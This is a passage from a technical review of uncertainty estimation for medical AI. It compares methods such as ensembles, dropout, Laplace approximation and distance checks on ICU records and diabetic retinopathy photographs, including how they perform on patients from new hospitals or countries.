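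The model's weights are the same in every run, so Band and colleagues class the result as data uncertainty only. The alterations also have to be harmless. Blurring can erase the microaneurysms that separate grade 0 from grade 1. In Jebeli and colleagues' tests for diabetic retinopathy, averaging predictions over altered photographs lowered one model's AUC from 0.819 to 0.766.

Some recent hospital-record models also make repeated runs, and the spread of the results is easy to misread. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that learn to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. Such a network generates many possible futures from a patient's history. If the patient dies in 12 of 100 futures, the predicted risk of death is 12%.

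The futures differ because the network draws each event at random, so their spread reflects data uncertainty as the model estimates it. The risk estimate also has sampling error, which more simulation would reduce. For a patient whose risk under the model is 10%, the estimate from 100 futures has a standard error of three percentage points. Neither the spread nor the sampling error measures model uncertainty. Measuring that would take several separately trained networks, and generating futures from even one takes a lot of computation. Solo and colleagues needed more than 1,500 hours on a high-end graphics processor to reproduce one earlier study.

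Counting futures is especially imprecise for rare outcomes. If a patient's risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the average, 100 futures will contain no events about 90% of the time, and the patient will look the same as one at average risk. Solo and colleagues' REACH method prevents the outcome from occurring in the simulation and records its probability at each step. If the probabilities at three steps are 2%, 5% and 1%, the risk from that future is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 7.8%. Averaging these risks across futures gives the same answer as counting in the long run, with less sampling error. Across 11 outcomes in two hospital systems, REACH and a related method matched the accuracy of counting outcomes in 100 futures while typically generating 2.5 to 3.4 times less data.

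*Uncertainty-Aware Foundation Models for Clinical Data* (Zhou, Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes a health-record model that represents each patient's condition as a bell curve, which should widen when measurements are missing. The model samples several possible conditions from the curve and averages the resulting predictions. Zhou and colleagues call the curve's width epistemic uncertainty, but we treat it here as mostly data uncertainty because a further blood test could narrow it. The width comes from a single trained network, so it may be too small for patients unlike those in the training data.

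### Putting the uncertainty in the last layer

Retraining a large pretrained network several times takes a lot of computation, so recent work on retinal images often leaves most of the network fixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) uses RETFound, a network pretrained on unlabelled retinal photographs, to turn each photograph into 1,024 numbers called features. Only a small final layer needs training, and the study compares several ways of making that layer estimate uncertainty, including a variational layer, which works as described above but has far fewer weights.

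Another is the Laplace approximation, which starts from a layer trained in the usual way. It measures how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as each weight moves away from its best value. Where the fit worsens quickly, the data have pinned the weight down, so it gets a narrow bell curve; otherwise it gets a wide one. For a new photograph with score z, these curves give a variance v for the score, and a standard approximation for the averaged probability is

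$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}}$$

where π is the usual 3.14. A score of 2 would normally mean a probability of 0.88. With a variance of 0.1 it stays at 0.88, but with a variance of 10 it falls to 0.71. The adjustment pulls probabilities towards 0.5 and never past it, so it can't change a decision made at 50%, though it can change one made at 80%. It needs no retraining, only the last layer's weights and the features of the training photographs.

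SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) is designed to make the variance grow with distance from the training data. It limits how much each layer can distort distances, so that clearly different photographs don't end up with nearly the same features. The last layer then passes the features through a large set of fixed random waves. A photograph far from the training data produces a pattern of wave values unlike any seen in training, which raises its variance. SNGP needs only one run per patient, but the whole network has to be retrained because the limits on distortion apply during training. Mardhani's version adds the new last layer to the fixed RETFound features, so it cannot detect that a photograph is unusual if RETFound has given it ordinary features.

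Similar shortcuts exist for language models, which some hospitals may use to read clinical notes. Developers often adapt these models by training small add-on tables of weights while keeping the original weights fixed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one method that learns bell curves for the add-on weights during this training and another that adds them afterwards without retraining.

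### Why copies can agree on unfamiliar patients

The copies can agree on a patient who is unlike those in the training data. Suppose a health-record model has an input for a new drug that no training patient received, so the input is always 0 in training. The training data then provide no information about the input's weight, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it towards 0 in every copy. When a hospital that uses the drug adopts the model, the input has almost no effect on any copy's prediction, so the copies agree with one another whatever the drug does.

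Something similar happens with images, because a classifier only needs to learn the features that separate its classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that separates cars from trucks and confidently labels a dog as a truck because the dog shares some truck-like features. Copies trained on the same cars and trucks can all make this mistake. In a retinal clinic, the equivalent could be yellow deposits from another eye disease that every copy mistakes for signs of diabetic damage.

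More training data can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to a last layer that distinguished aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the bell curves narrowed and the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it did about as badly as a single network. With narrower curves, the copies differ less in how they separate the known classes, but unfamiliar images can still appear. The experiments used everyday images and text, though the argument does not depend on the type of data.

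Mutual information may also be lower for larger networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained simple networks of different widths on handwritten digits. The wider ones had about the same accuracy but lower mutual information, including on images of clothing. Kirsch's hypothesis is that a wide network already works like an average of many smaller ones, and averages vary less than their parts. Despite their lower mutual information, the wider networks were slightly better at ranking clothing as more uncertain than digits. A clinic that replaces its model with a larger one therefore can't assume its old cut-off for mutual information still works.

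Copies that share a pretrained network can differ even less in their predictions. The "deep ensemble" in Jebeli and colleagues is five last layers on one fixed network, so all five lack any detail that the network discards. Fitting a linear last layer to fixed features also has essentially one best solution, which different random starts will nearly reach. The five layers probably differ mostly because each used a different split of the data. Results from such an ensemble are weak evidence about five fully separate networks.

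Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, point out that even in a perfect Bayesian calculation, the bell curves are fixed once training ends, so a new patient's data do not change them. Predictions can still spread out for an unusual patient, but only as far as those curves allow. Slavutsky and Blei instead use a second network that takes the new patient's data and outputs new curves for the last layer. To train it without data from a new site, they draw many small samples from the training set, so that the mix of patients varies by chance from one sample to the next.

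### Measuring distance from the training data

Since agreement is no proof of familiarity, another approach is to model the inputs directly. The most common version works on the network's features. For each class c, it stores the average feature list μ_c, along with one table Σ of how the features vary together. A new patient with features φ gets the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

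$$d^2=\min_c\,(\varphi-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\varphi-\mu_c)$$

The table Σ scales each difference by how much that feature normally varies. If a brightness feature normally varies by 10 units and a vessel feature by 1, a photograph that is 10 units off in brightness gets a squared distance of 1, and one that is 10 units off in the vessel feature gets 100. With RETFound's 1,024 features, the table has about a million entries, which are easy to store but hard to estimate well from the 2,930 APTOS photographs that Mardhani used for training.

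Li and colleagues found two reasons that distances between image features can fail to identify unfamiliar images. Sometimes familiar and unfamiliar images have overlapping features, so no distance can separate them. More often, most of the features are irrelevant to the difference and obscure the few that matter. Keeping only the relevant combinations of features improved the AUC for detecting unfamiliar images by more than 0.10 on average. But choosing those combinations required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one set worked poorly on others. This is less of an obstacle for a hospital preparing for one known site, since it can collect photographs there before launch.

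A patient's distance from the training data also differs from the risk of error. Slavutsky and Blei compare two models, each with a single input. One is trained on data close to the boundary between the classes, and it can be right about distant patients because they are easy cases. The other is trained only on extreme cases and can fail near the boundary. Similarly, a grading network trained only on healthy eyes and proliferative disease could fail on mild and moderate disease. A large distance is a reason to check a prediction, but it can't show whether the prediction is wrong.

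### Predicting where experts will disagree

Retinal photographs offer one more source of information, because several doctors can grade the same image. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained networks to predict the doctors' disagreement directly. One target was the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to a photograph would differ:

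$$U=1-\sum_{l}\hat p_l^{\,2}$$

Here p̂_l is the share of doctors who gave grade l. If three doctors give grades 1, 1 and 2, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and U is 1 − 4/9 − 1/9 = 0.44. Grades of 1, 1 and 4 give the same U, although that disagreement is much more serious. The variance of the grades, which is the team's other target, is 0.22 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Another method is to train a network to predict the share of doctors who give each grade, then calculate disagreement from those shares. Raghu and colleagues prove that this overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the network lacks, such as the patient's history. Suppose two patients' photographs look the same, but doctors who know the histories all give the first patient grade 1 and the second grade 2. The doctors don't disagree about either patient. The network can't tell the photographs apart,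 so it predicts that half the doctors will give each patient grade 1 and half grade 2, which gives a disagreement of 0.5. A network trained on the disagreement itself has a target of 0 for both photographs and correctly predicts 0.

The gain in practice was small. The direct method identified photographs with high disagreement with an AUC of 0.781, against 0.766 for the best version of the alternative. The team then tested both methods on a second set of photographs. Most of these had more than ten specialist grades, and all had a consensus grade that three doctors had reached by discussion. The direct method ranked these photographs by how far individual grades were from the consensus about as well as a sample of five doctors' grades could, and the alternative did about as well as a sample of four. The two methods were almost equally good at predicting whether the typical doctor and the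 consensus disagreed about referral, with AUCs of 0.862 for the direct method and 0.855 for the alternative.

Predicted disagreement is a form of data uncertainty. It reflects how the doctors graded the training photographs, and nothing in the method makes it rise for photographs from a new camera. If all the doctors overlook the same faint lesion, the method treats the photograph as an easy case. The method also has no direct equivalent for outcomes such as death, because experts have nothing to disagree about.

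### Choosing a method

The choice of method often depends on how much access a site has to the model. A hospital that buys a sealed product can usually calculate only the entropy or run test-time augmentation, and neither measures model uncertainty. With access to the features, a site can add a last-layer method and a distance check with little extra computation, and the two can catch different problems. A full ensemble makes most sense for a team that trains its own network. In Jebeli and colleagues' comparison, the methods that need more computation did not consistently beat the plain probability, so a site should test any extra method on its own patients before adopting it. Conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a list of plausible answers, can be added to most of these methods.

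| Method | Extra computing per patient | Access needed | Retraining | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability or entropy | None | Output only | None | Data uncertainty |
| Test-time augmentation | One run per altered image, such as 20 | Output only | None | Data uncertainty |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5 to 50 runs | Weights and code | None if the network has dropout | Both kinds |
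| Deep ensemble | One run per copy, such as 3 to 5 | Training data and code | Full, once per copy | Both kinds |
| Variational network | Several runs | Training data and code | Full | Both kinds |
| Last-layer Laplace | Very little | Last-layer weights and training features | None | Both kinds, but model uncertainty only in the last layer |
| SNGP | Very little | Training data and code | Full, or the last layer only in a weaker version | Both kinds, with model uncertainty based on distance |
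| Distance in feature space | Very little | Features of old and new patients | None | Unfamiliarity only |
| Predicted expert disagreement | One run of a second model | Photographs with several grades each | A new model | Data uncertainty from grading |

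## Testing uncertainty on clinical records

Most tests of these methods on hospital records involve predicting death in intensive care, because the MIMIC and eICU datasets are public and record who died. One large experiment measured how much the predictions of equally good networks differ for the same patient. Later studies kept a group of patients out of the training data and found that uncertainty mostly didn't rise when the models were tested on those patients.

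### Two hundred networks that differ only by chance

Dusenberry and colleagues trained their recurrent network 200 times on MIMIC-III, changing only the random seed. The 200 networks performed almost equally well on the test patients. Their AUC for death in hospital averaged 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003) and their ECE averaged 0.016 (standard deviation 0.004), so these metrics would give a developer little basis for choosing among them.

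Across 200 networks, the highest and lowest predicted risks for a single patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. Two networks picked at random would usually differ by much less, and an ensemble of five would tend to show a smaller spread. Predictions varied less, on average, for patients who survived.

Two networks can disagree in this way and still have the same AUC and ECE. Suppose two patients both survive, and one network gives them risks of 10% and 60% while another gives them 60% and 10%. Both networks assign the same two risks to survivors, so their AUC and ECE are the same. But a ward that watches high-risk patients more closely would watch a different patient depending on which network it used.

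To see whether the spread changed decisions, the team set each network's alert threshold so that it caught 70% of the deaths. They looked at how many of the 200 networks put a given patient above their thresholds. The networks agreed on one patient but were heavily split on another, so whether the second patient triggered an alert would depend on a random number drawn before training. The paper gives only these two examples and does not count how many other patients' decisions would change with the choice of network. The networks also disagreed about some patients' most likely diagnosis at discharge.

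Averaging the 200 predictions barely changed the overall scores. The AUC rose to 0.864 and the ECE stayed at 0.016, so the ensemble is useful mainly for showing how much the predictions vary.

Running 200 networks of 6.16 million weights each is impractical, so the team also tested the variational version that puts bell curves only on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent drugs, laboratory values and words. This version has 7.22 million values in total, and it had a test AUC of 0.861 and an ECE of 0.016. Its spread resembled the ensemble's for the four patients the team plotted, which is weak evidence that the two methods agree in general. The version with bell curves only on the output layer did slightly worse, with an AUC of 0.857 and an ECE of 0.024. On eICU, where the team retrained every model from scratch, the embedding version had an AUC of 0.773 and the ensemble had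 0.787.

The bell curves also show which inputs the network has learned little about. Common words in the clinical notes, such as "the" and "no", had the narrowest curves, while rare words such as "parvus", which occurred 132 times, had some of the widest. Frequency was not the only influence on width, since "tracing" had the fifth-narrowest curve but appeared about a quarter less often than the other nine words in the narrowest ten.

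Uncertainty rose steadily with age and was slightly higher for women than for men. Death rates followed the same pattern, which probably explains part of it, since predictions around 2% have less room to vary than predictions around 30%. More worryingly, those of the 200 networks that were better at identifying deaths among men tended to be worse at identifying them among women, with a correlation of −0.44. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the patients flagged as high-risk actually die. Performance for the oldest quarter of adults also correlated negatively with performance for the other groups, though more weakly. A hospital that picks the network with the best overall score could therefore unknowingly pick one that is worse for women.

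Dusenberry and colleagues trained and tested their MIMIC-III networks only on patients from the same Boston hospital, and their eICU networks only on patients from eICU. The results show that networks can disagree about the kinds of patients they were trained on, but not whether disagreement grows for unfamiliar kinds. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) lists applicability, meaning whether a model suits the patient at all, as a separate source of uncertainty.

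### Patients missing from the training data

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested this. They worked at Pacmed, a Dutch company whose software helps intensive-care doctors decide when to discharge patients. Using 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, they trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of each stay. They turned 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, into 588 numbers per stay, including the minimum, the average and the number of readings over different parts of the 48 hours.

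Their classifiers included logistic regression, single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a variational network and three kinds of ensemble. They compared these with two density models, which learn what typical inputs look like and ignore the outcome. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar records well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar patient. The other was probabilistic principal component analysis, a simpler method that estimates how likely a record is.

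The team scored each method with a detection AUC, which measures how well the method's uncertainty ranks unfamiliar patients above familiar ones. A score below 0.5 means the method tends to be more certain about the unfamiliar patients.

They removed one group at a time from the training data, such as all women, all Black patients, everyone with epilepsy or all emergency admissions, and put the group back for testing. The methods distinguished only newborns in MIMIC-III from patients like those in the training data. The autoencoder and the other density model also failed on the other groups, although their failures were less extreme.

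A group can differ from the training data on average even when its individual members resemble patients in that data. In MIMIC-III, 64% of the features differed significantly between elective admissions and the remaining patients, not far below the 70% for newborns. But with thousands of patients, even a small difference in averages can be statistically significant. In a plot of eICU patients, the elective admissions were scattered among everyone else.

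Models trained without emergency admissions predicted death among these patients with AUCs of only about 0.71 to 0.75, except for the variational network, which did worse. Yet the models' uncertainty estimates were barely better than chance at identifying emergency patients. Ulmer and colleagues warn that such a model would make poor predictions confidently, and that staff might treat several patients before noticing. The test is harsher than most real changes in patient population, because emergency patients made up 87% of the MIMIC-III data. Excluding them removed most of the training examples, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

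The team then tested models trained on MIMIC-III on eICU, and vice versa. The density models detected the change best. The variational network and one of the ensembles detected it well when moved from MIMIC-III to eICU, but not in the other direction. This time, failing to detect the change did little harm to the ranking of patients. Most networks had an AUC of 0.87 for predicting death in both directions, although AUC does not measure calibration.

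Corrupted data should have been the easiest to detect. The team picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this with 100 different features. As the multiplier grew, most classifiers became more confident, and their detection scores fell well below 0.5. The density models, the variational network and the anchored ensemble avoided this. However, the variational network's AUC for predicting death was only about 0.6, so its uncertainty probably reflects poor training. The anchored ensemble pulls each copy towards a different random set of weights, which keeps the copies more varied but slightly lowers AUC (0.837 against 0.847 for an ordinary ensemble on MIMIC-III).

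### How a typing error makes a model more confident

A model with a single input is enough to show why this happens. Suppose it predicts death from blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, with

$$z = 0.5\times\text{lactate}-3,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A nurse measures a lactate of 2.0 but leaves out the decimal point and records it as 20. The last column of the table gives the range of predictions from five copies of the model, whose weights are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 instead of all being 0.5.

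| Lactate in the record | Score z | Predicted risk | Entropy | Range across five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 0.53 bits | 10% to 14% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 35% to 65% |
| 20 | 7 | 99.9% | 0.01 bits | 99.3% to 99.99% |
| 200 | 97 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | Almost none |

The model's boundary is at a lactate of 6, where the predicted risk of death is 50%, and its entropy depends only on how far a patient is from that boundary. The typing error moves a low-risk patient far across the boundary, so the model predicts near-certain death and the entropy falls from 0.53 bits to 0.01.

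The ensemble does not help because all five copies have learned that higher lactate means higher risk. Their scores move further apart, ranging from 5 to 9 at a lactate of 20, but all of them convert to probabilities close to 1. The probabilities would differ widely only if some copies had learned the opposite direction. A copy with a weight of −0.1, for example, would give a risk of 0.7% at a lactate of 20, while the others would give a risk close to 100%. The anchored ensemble's copies are more varied, which is a likely reason it did better.

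Many neural networks behave like the lactate model far from their training data. The standard ones in these experiments use units that pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Once an input is extreme enough, increasing it further switches no more units on or off, so the score changes along a straight line. Unless that line is flat, the probability approaches 0 or 1. Temperature scaling can't prevent this. It divides the score by a constant, so a more extreme input still produces the same probability.

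In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) argue that if a model has learned that risk rises with temperature, it is reasonable for it to give an extremely high risk to a patient at 100 °C, although no such patient exists. In a hospital, however, a recorded temperature of 100 is much more likely to be in Fahrenheit, which is 37.8 °C and at most a slight fever. A simple rule that rejects impossible values would catch this error before the model runs, but it wouldn't catch an unusual combination of values that are each normal.

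Missing data can also lower a model's estimated uncertainty. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of models that simulate patients' futures, cites a study that hid half of the time points from a model. The model's forecast errors rose sharply, but its uncertainty, measured by the variance from Monte Carlo dropout, fell.

### When uncertainty follows risk

The results from Meijerink and colleagues, published a few months before *Trust Issues*, are more encouraging. They used the same 21,139 MIMIC-III stays and held out similar groups. Their density model, a variational autoencoder, detected every held-out group better than chance. Their ensembles detected most groups poorly, but their uncertainty seemed to be higher where their predictions were worse. They gave higher uncertainty to emergency admissions, which they ranked badly, than to elective admissions, which they ranked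 well. If that pattern held generally, it would matter more than detecting unfamiliar patients, because a hospital needs warnings about errors.

The later study found almost no detection of the same emergency group, so the pattern is fragile. Some of it could also simply reflect differences in predicted risk. Most intensive care patients have a predicted risk of death well below 50%, and in that range entropy rises with risk, from 0.29 bits at 5% to 0.72 bits at 20%. Planned-surgery patients usually have a lower risk than emergency patients, so a model will tend to give them lower entropy whether or not it has seen such patients before. A fairer test would compare familiar and unfamiliar patients with the same predicted risk.

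Class weighting also affects which patients get high entropy scores. For their tests on held-out groups, Meijerink and colleagues gave deaths more weight in training. About 13% of the patients died, so if the weights fully balance deaths and survivors, a patient with a real risk of 13% gets a prediction of 50%, which has the highest possible entropy.

Without the weighting, setting aside the most uncertain patients (those with the highest entropy) lowered the AUC for those who remained. The removed patients were mostly the ones at higher risk, which left very few deaths in the remaining group. With the weighting, setting aside uncertain patients raised the AUC, and ensembles gained more than single models did. However, a hospital would rarely want to set aside more than 20% of its patients, and at that level the ensembles' advantage was small. The weighting also made the calibration much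 worse, but a correction fitted on separate patients brought the ECE back to about 0.02. All of these patients came from the same hospital as the training data.

### Detecting a new hospital or a new kind of patient

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) ran a much larger comparison on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. They tested seven density models and 17 detectors that work on top of a trained classifier. The classifiers were a plain network, a ResNet (which has shortcuts between layers) and a transformer (the design behind language models). The table gives detection AUCs for four combinations.

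| Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | Highest class probability, plain network | Highest class probability, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, after training on MIMIC-IV | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.134 | 0.661 |
| MIMIC-IV, after training on eICU | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.512 | 0.743 |
| Other units, after training on a heart unit | 0.794 | 0.740 | 0.660 | 0.776 |
| Younger patients, after training on over-70s | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.524 | 0.534 |
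| One value multiplied by 10 | 0.764 | 0.724 | 0.457 | 0.484 |
| One value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.218 | 0.629 |

(The last four rows are for MIMIC-IV.)

The 0.134 in the first row means that in about 87% of pairs, the plain network was more confident about the eICU patient than about the patient from its own hospital. When the network was trained on eICU instead, its score was near chance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that this is because eICU covers many hospitals, so a network trained on it has seen more variety. The transformer was less prone to overconfidence, and its detection improved as the corrupted values grew. They attribute both results to its attention mechanism, which relates each input to the others. But on a simple two-input problem, the transformer was still highly confident in some regions far from the data.

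They conclude that detecting patients from a very different source is almost solved, but this is of limited use to a hospital about to adopt a model. A detection AUC of 0.998 means that nearly every eICU patient is scored as more unusual than nearly every MIMIC-IV patient. If a hospital referred all of those patients to a clinician, the model would have almost none left to assess. The inputs also include the number of times staff took each measurement, so a detector may be responding to charting habits that have little to do with illness. Finding the particular patients a model will get wrong is harder, and the tests closest to that task, such as the one on age, gave results close to chance.

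Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, tested whether models predict less accurately for unusual patients. They used records from 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals to predict which patients would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. An autoencoder scored how unusual each patient was. The model trained at the Amsterdam academic hospital had a lower AUC on its own patients as this score rose. The models from the other two hospitals had a lower AUC on those Amsterdam patients overall, but it was fairly stable across most scores. All the models did worse on the most unusual 1% of patients, so the score is reasonable for flagging extreme cases but a poor guide to accuracy for other patients.

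Of the heart-surgery patients at the Amsterdam academic hospital, 2.2% died or returned to intensive care within the week. A model from a hospital that does no heart surgery predicted 6.0%. A model from a hospital called OLVG, which has thousands of these patients, predicted 8.5%, although it had been nearly right for OLVG's own heart-surgery patients (4.7% predicted, 4.3% observed). An alarm for missing patient groups would not have been enough to prevent the larger error, because the OLVG model had been trained on heart-surgery patients.

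### Pretrained models of health records

A record foundation model is a large neural network that learns general patterns from the records of many patients, often by predicting each patient's next event. A hospital can then adapt it to predict a particular outcome. Researchers hope this broad training will make the model's confidence more reliable when the patient population changes.

In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested a model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients at two other hospitals. One was a children's hospital in Toronto, where the median age was 7, and the other was the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV, where it was 56. Across eight outcomes, such as death and low blood sugar, the model's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.005 in Toronto and 0.007 in Boston. The team also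 trained models on each hospital's own data with gradient boosting, a standard method for tables, and these had ECEs of 0.015 and 0.016.

The foundation model only converted each record into a list of numbers. The team then fitted a logistic regression to local outcomes to produce the probabilities, so these figures do not show that Stanford's probabilities stay calibrated in Toronto. A low ECE is also easier to reach when the outcome is rare, and only 0.6% of the Toronto patients died. The study is good evidence that a hospital can reuse such a model if it has its own outcome data for fitting the regression.

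The Stanford model also lacked many of the codes that the other hospitals use. It processed 51% fewer coded events in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston than models trained at those sites. If a new drug's code is removed before the record reaches the network, the drug can't make the predictions more uncertain. A site can count these lost codes before launch without any outcome data.

Accuracy tends to fall more when a model's outcome predictions are not retrained at the new hospital. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) tested a model trained on MIMIC data at the University of Chicago Medical Center. Its AUC rose slightly for one of four outcomes, from 0.882 to 0.905, but fell for the other three, in one case from 0.792 to 0.606. Further training on Chicago data raised that AUC to 0.760. These AUCs are for patients whom an anomaly score had classed as ordinary, so much of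 the loss was among patients the score would not have flagged. Chicago patients with higher anomaly scores also tended to have worse outcomes, so the score, like entropy, may partly reflect how ill a patient is.

Calibration can fail in a similar way, as *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) shows for a smaller network that predicts death. After a correction fitted on MIMIC-IV, the network's calibration slope there was between 0.90 and 0.98. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. With the same correction, the slope in eICU was 0.72, so the model was overconfident at the new hospitals. Gradient boosting did somewhat better, at 0.84. *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (2024) tested several kinds of model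 across eleven databases and also found that calibration got worse on outside data. Dementia was the worst case, probably because age strongly predicts it and patients' ages differed between databases.

With larger training sets, fewer patients are truly unfamiliar to the model. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on 118 million patients' records. But Comet calculates probabilities by simulating a patient's possible futures, so a single copy doesn't measure model uncertainty. The same is true of the smaller models that Solo and colleagues studied.

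Tabular foundation models, another recent type, take a table of past patients as input and predict the outcome for a new row. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested them on simulated patients. The simulation gives each patient's true risk, so it avoids ECE's problem of errors cancelling out within a bin. In 36 or 37 of 48 scenarios, the models' calibration slopes were about as good as those of a form of logistic regression designed for small samples. Even 3,000 training patients did not guarantee good calibration for any of the models.

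The cleanest outside test leaves the model unchanged. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* tested Delphi-2M this way, training it on data from 400,000 British volunteers and then using it to make predictions for 1.9 million Danes. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical forecasting studies, found few outside tests and several papers that did not report ECE.

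### Language models that read records

A general language model can also estimate risk from a record converted into text, without local training data. The probability can come from how strongly the model favors one of two answers, such as 1 for death and 0 for survival. *ViSTA* (2026) points out that language models can be biased toward one answer for reasons unrelated to the patient, which can push the probabilities to extremes. In the paper's tests, an unadapted model with 9 billion weights was given charts of patients' measurements. It had large calibration errors for death and ranked patients poorly.

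Training on clinical outcomes can improve calibration a lot. *TRIAGE* (2026) compared methods on five datasets of patient measurements taken at irregular times. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, without adaptation, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239. A language model fine-tuned on worked examples had an ECE of 0.180, and adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, lowered it to 0.038. Unadapted models were also less accurate. GPT-5.1, since replaced by newer models, scored well below a small specialised network on two of the datasets.

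*Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) found that an adapted language model was well calibrated too. On three of four tasks, its calibration slope was closer to 1 than those of the strongest alternatives. The training and test patients both came from MIMIC-IV, so this result applies to a hospital whose records the model was trained on.

*MedJev* (2026), which tests language models without any local training, notes that a change in prevalence is a further problem at a new hospital. The prevalence formula is hard to apply because it requires the old prevalence, and a general language model has no clear one. Correcting for the change requires local outcomes instead.

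There is little evidence on how these models behave with unfamiliar patients. *CURA* (2026) reports that most studies of clinical language models focus on ranking and give little attention to calibration. It also cites work in which uncertainty methods based on generated text were overconfident when the inputs differed from the training data. Ulmer and colleagues found the same failure in much smaller networks, so a hospital should not assume that a language model will be less certain about patients unlike those in its training data.

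## Testing uncertainty on retinal images from another country or clinic

Studies of hospital records mostly test whether uncertainty rises for unfamiliar patients. Studies of retinal photographs more often test whether sending the most uncertain photographs to a clinician removes the model's mistakes, which is closer to what a screening programme needs. It usually does when the photographs come from the same source as the training data. On photographs from another country, the results range from nearly as good as on the original source to worse than picking photographs at random.

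### How the referral test works

The test requires photographs with known grades. Researchers run the model on all of them, rank them by uncertainty, and remove the most uncertain share, as if a clinician had taken over those cases. They then score the model on the remaining photographs. Repeating this for every share from 0% to nearly 100% gives a referral curve.

Two reference lines help in reading the curve. Random referral barely changes accuracy, so its line is flat. A perfect ranking would refer every mistake before any correct answer, so a model that is wrong on 11% of photographs would reach 100% accuracy on the rest once a clinician had taken that 11%. Most real curves lie between these lines, but a curve can fall below the random line if the model is more certain of its mistakes than of its correct answers.

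A programme can use the curve to find how many photographs it must refer to reach a target accuracy, or what accuracy it can reach by referring only as many as its graders have time for. Both uses assume that the clinic's photographs resemble those used to produce the curve.

The test goes back to Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained a network on 35,126 EyePACS photographs and measured uncertainty by the spread of its Monte Carlo dropout predictions. Referring the most uncertain 30% of the EyePACS test photographs raised the AUC for referable disease from 0.927 to 0.956. Doing the same with 1,200 photographs from the French Messidor collection, which the network had never seen, raised it from 0.955 to 0.978. In the harder task of detecting any retinopathy, accuracy was at least 90% after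 referring the most uncertain 20%, compared with about 87% after referring a random 20% as a control. Ranking photographs by the network's ordinary probability did not consistently improve performance.

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, were the first to train networks on EyePACS and test their uncertainty on the Indian APTOS photographs. Their networks were small, with about 2.5 million weights, and did worse on APTOS. With Monte Carlo dropout, the AUC was 0.821 on EyePACS and 0.740 on APTOS. Referring the most uncertain half of the APTOS photographs to a clinician raised the AUC to 0.799. The same referral raised the AUC of an ensemble of dropout networks from 0.772 to 0.823 and that of a plain network from 0.738 to 0.763, while referring photographs at random barely changed the AUC.

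So the early evidence was reassuring. Accuracy fell in a new country, but uncertainty still pointed to many of the mistakes.

### When disease is more severe than in training

Band and colleagues extended this work into a larger set of experiments called the RETINA Benchmark, using a network about ten times the size of the earlier one. They compared six ways of training it, each as a single network and as an ensemble of three, for twelve methods in total. For each method, they tried at least 32 combinations of settings and retrained the best combination from six random starts. They used total entropy as the measure of uncertainty.

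One experiment tested models on disease more severe than any in the training data. The team trained on 33,545 EyePACS photographs showing at most moderate disease and tested on 3,524 showing severe or proliferative disease. Every test photograph shows referable disease, so accuracy here equals sensitivity.

The plain network caught 74.4% of these cases. When the team referred the most uncertain half of the images, the network caught 93.2% of the cases in the other half. Missed cases fell from about 900 to about 120, whereas random referral would have left about 450. With Monte Carlo dropout, sensitivity rose from 86.4% to 99.5%. All twelve methods improved, although one variational network rose only from 52.0% to 59.3%.

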